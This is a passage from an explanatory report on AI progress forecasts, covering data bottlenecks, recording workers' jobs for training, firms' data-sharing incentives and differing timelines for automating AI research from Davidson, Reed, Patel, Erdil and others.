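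Progress since then has gone against the forecast of a stall. The 50% time horizon has grown from under two hours in 2025 to about a work week and now doubles every 3.6 months. Thousands of OpenAI agents shared the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that a large project doesn't always have to fit into one model's input. Agents can divide the reading in the same way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described a model sending many copies of itself through a large program and collecting their reports.

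This is only a partial test, because METR's tasks are self-contained and few of them take people more than a day. A shortage of long-form data should show up when horizons grow from weeks to months. If the current pace continues, they will pass one month around mid-2027.

AI 2027's date looks too early by the forecast's own measure. Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 500 times a 40-hour week, which takes about nine more doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would end in mid-2029, or in autumn 2028 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a possibility the forecasters took seriously. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% would add about a year. On these figures, the forecast is off by a few years at most, which is the short end of the critic's range, and the delay need not be related to data.

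Developers could also pay for the missing records. AI 2027 assumed that companies would hire 20,000 people to record themselves on long tasks. If each person finished two six-month projects a year, they would produce 40,000 records annually. At Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour, the labour would cost about $4.4 billion a year, which the largest developers can afford. The delay is harder to avoid, because a six-month project takes six months to record, and replacing a flawed first batch takes another six.

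### Reed's case for a slower takeoff

Delays like these are central to Tom Reed's forecast. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Making models learn more efficiently would not solve the problem, because they still couldn't learn from records that don't exist.

Reed applies this to AI research as well as to the wider economy. In Transformer's summary of the argument, AI research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research programmes, running computing clusters the size of small cities and producing the chips inside them. Each skill requires real-world experience. Reed expects small delays to add up, making the takeoff several years longer. For example, if a developer needed four rounds, each with six months of recording and three months of training and testing, the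 work would take three years. Reed also doubts that an automated researcher would be much good at inventing new paradigms, which both sides think AI will need.

The argument is stronger for some of these skills than for others. An AI company can't record TSMC's engineers without TSMC's permission, but it can record its own researchers, and it doesn't need to make chips to improve its software on the chips it already has. The hardest skill to teach may be deciding which large experiments to run. Greenblatt considers this the least checkable part of AI research because a company gets only a few tries at full scale. He thinks developers could partly get around this by training smaller models, which would give them more tries.

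If Reed is wrong about AI research but right about other work, self-improvement could be fast inside AI companies, but its effects could still take years to reach factories and hospitals. Tom Davidson treats AI research and other work as separate questions.

### Davidson on automating AI research

Davidson's essay for Forethought, the source of the distinction between quantity, quality and coverage, divides future progress into three phases. First, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI then rapidly improves its own software inside data centres. Finally, it learns the thousands of other jobs in the economy.

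Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data that demonstrates good judgement about research. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Better transfer would shorten the delay. Davidson doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

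The second phase begins roughly when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson doesn't expect data quantity to matter much in this phase. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment.

One exception is that some improvements work better in larger training runs, so progress might be only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computing. Forecasters describe this kind of feedback with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, so if r were 1.4, halving it to 0.7 would end the acceleration. Davidson considers this a very plausible way for an intelligence explosion to fail. Classing it as a computing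 problem makes sense when working out the remedy, but doesn't make the forecast any less uncertain.

### Data above the human level

Two data problems remain in the second phase, and the first is quality. Developers have improved their data mostly by filtering out bad text and paying experts, and both methods draw on what people already know. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result.

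Davidson argues that this would slow every step, but each step would still be shorter than the last. Suppose that three successive improvements would have taken six months, four months and just under three. If each takes 50% longer, they take nine, six and four months, so progress still accelerates.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. In the example, each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If making good enough data also became g times harder at each step, the ratio would be 2/3 × g, and progress would stop accelerating once g reached 1.5. A constant handicap is plausible where checking stays easy, since a program that checks proofs works on difficult proofs as well as easy ones. It is less plausible for research ideas whose value can be measured only in ever larger experiments. The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence that AI can go beyond human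 examples where checking is easy, but they don't show whether it can do so where ever larger experiments are needed.

Davidson calls the other problem the paradigm tax. Current models have learned about the Transformer, the design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be only a few papers about it at first. Models learn poorly from so little text, and might therefore be worse at research on the new design than on the old one.

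Davidson expects that having AI write the missing tutorials would help, but it would take substantial resources because the material has to show the idea in many different uses. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of rewriting a document levels off, so paraphrasing a few papers would not be enough. Examples of the new design working in real experiments would add more, but producing them would take computing power. Once training methods let models master an idea from a few documents, this extra material will no longer be needed.

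Davidson would be surprised if these two problems together more than doubled the length of the second phase. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, made partly because data in many fields has already come close to the level of human experts, apparently without slowing progress there.

### From a good learner to a good employee

After the second phase, AI would be excellent at research but would not have trained on most other jobs. Davidson expects it to learn them quickly, because by then its learning methods should be at least as sample-efficient as people's. Those methods might include better training from scratch, synthetic data or a new approach. Davidson emphasizes learning during a task, with the model keeping its notes as internal numerical "thoughts" instead of words.

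Sceptics reply that a method developed on digital tasks may fail in messier settings. Davidson answers that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained models transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either game. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. Similarly, human brains can learn string theory although they evolved on the savanna.

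AlphaZero and the Transformer show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it can learn the field from little data. AlphaZero needed millions of practice matches for each game, and the Transformer needed enormous new datasets for images and video. Only the human example shows learning from little data, and it is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because people designed modern jobs, textbooks and tools to suit the way people learn.

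Davidson's proposed test would provide better evidence. Researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then try it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems, along with a few physical tasks. Success on such different tasks would be impressive, but on most of them the learner would find out fairly soon whether it had succeeded. A manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year, and slow feedback also helped delay self-driving cars.

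Jobs also depend on local knowledge. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such tasks, so nobody can build a training programme for each one. A learner as good as Davidson expects could pick them up by watching, but without one, developers would need new data for every new employer.

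### Recording every occupation

Davidson gives an example of how quickly developers could collect the data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. (The exact figure is 333 person-years.)

Davidson doesn't estimate what this would cost, so the figures here are this report's own calculations. Four months at 40 hours a week is about 693 hours per person. At $111 an hour, recording 1,000 people would cost about $77 million. The official US classification has about 870 occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would cost about $67 billion, roughly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spend on research computing in a year. At $31 an hour, the average for AI trainers, the total would be about $19 billion.

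Those totals cover only wages, and they leave out:

- cameras, storage and the computing needed to train on the recordings
- payments to employers, and the legal work of protecting customers and patients
- narration, checking and repeated attempts
- specialities within an occupation, and jobs that differ from one country to another

Many occupations overlap, which would also lower the cost. People who record their normal work already earn a salary, so a developer might pay them much less than $111 an hour for the recording.

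Organising the work could be harder than paying for it. The plan needs 870,000 people and about 600 million hours of recording. Mercor's experts worked about 3.7 million hours in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would need about 80 years to work 600 million hours.

The cost depends far more on how efficiently the AI learns than on wages. Suppose a person needs five years on the job to become good at it:

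| AI's data needs compared with a person's | Experience needed per occupation | People recording for four months | Wages for 870 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 years | 15 | $1 billion |
| 67 times as much | 333 years | 1,000 | $67 billion |
| 400 times as much | 2,000 years | 6,000 | $400 billion |
| 180,000 times as much | 900,000 years | 2.7 million | $180 trillion |

Davidson's example would therefore work even if AI needed 67 times as much experience as a person. The 400-fold row uses the gap that remained in language learning after the largest savings researchers have measured or calculated, and the last row uses the raw gap for Qwen3. Neither gap necessarily applies to learning a job, because a pretrained model already knows a great deal. But the table shows how much the forecast depends on the second phase producing a better learner, since otherwise recording every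 occupation would be impossible rather than a large corporate project.

The total years of experience recorded also don't show whether the recordings cover long or infrequent tasks. A thousand four-month recordings contain no complete five-year project, and most would miss an accountant's year-end. The shortage of long-form data that the LessWrong critic described therefore recurs here. As in robotics, recordings of experts would also seldom show how to recover from mistakes. Davidson accepts that some skills are specific to a single role, and expects AI to learn those more slowly by shadowing the person in that role, like an apprentice.

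### Firms that keep their data

Recording people at work requires their employers' consent, and Davidson considers this the larger uncertainty. A company's private records and know-how may set it apart from competitors. If it lets a developer train a general model on this information, its competitors can use the model too. Companies that sell AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data.

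Davidson expects many companies to sell eventually, because their data could be worth more to an AI developer than to them. If a company expects $100 million in future profits and its data would earn a developer $500 million, any price in between benefits both. Developers could pay in shares. Companies might still hold out for more, or refuse because their managers want to keep running the business.

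A data owner has more power to hold out when no one else has similar data. Two insurers with much the same records have little power to refuse, because once one sells, the other's records lose most of their value. TSMC has no close substitute, so it could demand far more or refuse to sell. The data that Reed considers most important may therefore be the hardest to buy.

Davidson finds exclusive deals more promising. In these, a developer trains a separate model that only one company can use. This protects the company's advantage but loses the benefit of combining records. A department of 60 people produces only 20 years of experience in four months, so the model would have to learn much more efficiently than one trained on data from 1,000 people. Distrust of the developer, resistance from employees and legal limits on customer data could also prevent a deal.

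Davidson thinks that in competitive industries, companies that refuse will lose business to those that agree, and that AI will learn to automate most work there within a year of the second phase. This reasoning is much weaker for courts, schools and public hospitals, which rarely lose customers to a faster competitor. If most firms held out, they would delay the automation of their own work but would not stop AI from improving at research.

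### Patel's change of view

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast has moved further than any other here. In December 2025, he expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. In June 2026, he still argued that AI needs large amounts of expert data to learn each skill. That month, in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, he asked whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

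By November, Patel had changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel thinks AI research is similar in the ways that matter. Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can test that with an experiment. Many advances also combine existing ideas. The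 AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. However, invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic withheld many of the data points and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptics' case that AI still automates only short pieces of research, and that each improvement requires more resources than the last.

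The experiment Patel was planning with Jerry Han gives the most direct answer to his earlier worry about data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, reports that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs do. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. That is work for AI researchers rather than lawyers or doctors, so if AI can do AI research, it can do this work too.

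This result supports Greenblatt in his dispute with Patel over expert data, but only for pretraining on public datasets. Patel's June argument was mostly about the tasks and demonstrations that experts supply for post-training, which the experiment did not cover. His new forecast, like Davidson's, depends on research by AI producing a general learner that no longer needs such tasks and demonstrations. Patel says GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor. If research by AI improved scores on checkable tasks but not learning on the job, his 2030 date would lose its main support, and his earlier range of roughly 2030 to 2035 for human-level learning on the job might also be too early.

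Other forecasters moved their dates too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes several who expected faster progress after METR's report. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some of them are overreacting, and he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In August, Greenblatt gave later median dates of around 2030 or 2031 for automating AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats people at every job.

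### Erdil's longer estimate

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

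Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much AI could achieve with the resources it already has. In a software-only explosion, the amount of computing power is fixed, and the amount of data not made by AI is roughly fixed. Progress would have to keep accelerating through many tenfold gains in how efficiently AI uses both. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away" once research accelerates.

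Erdil's estimate would be much earlier if AI could develop a far more efficient learning method without new data from the world, because full automation would no longer have to wait for years of data collection. Kokotajlo's would be later if research sped up but each new job still needed thousands of recorded examples. Some evidence may arrive soon, because Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. How much practice AI needs for a game it has never seen will be more informative than whether it wins.
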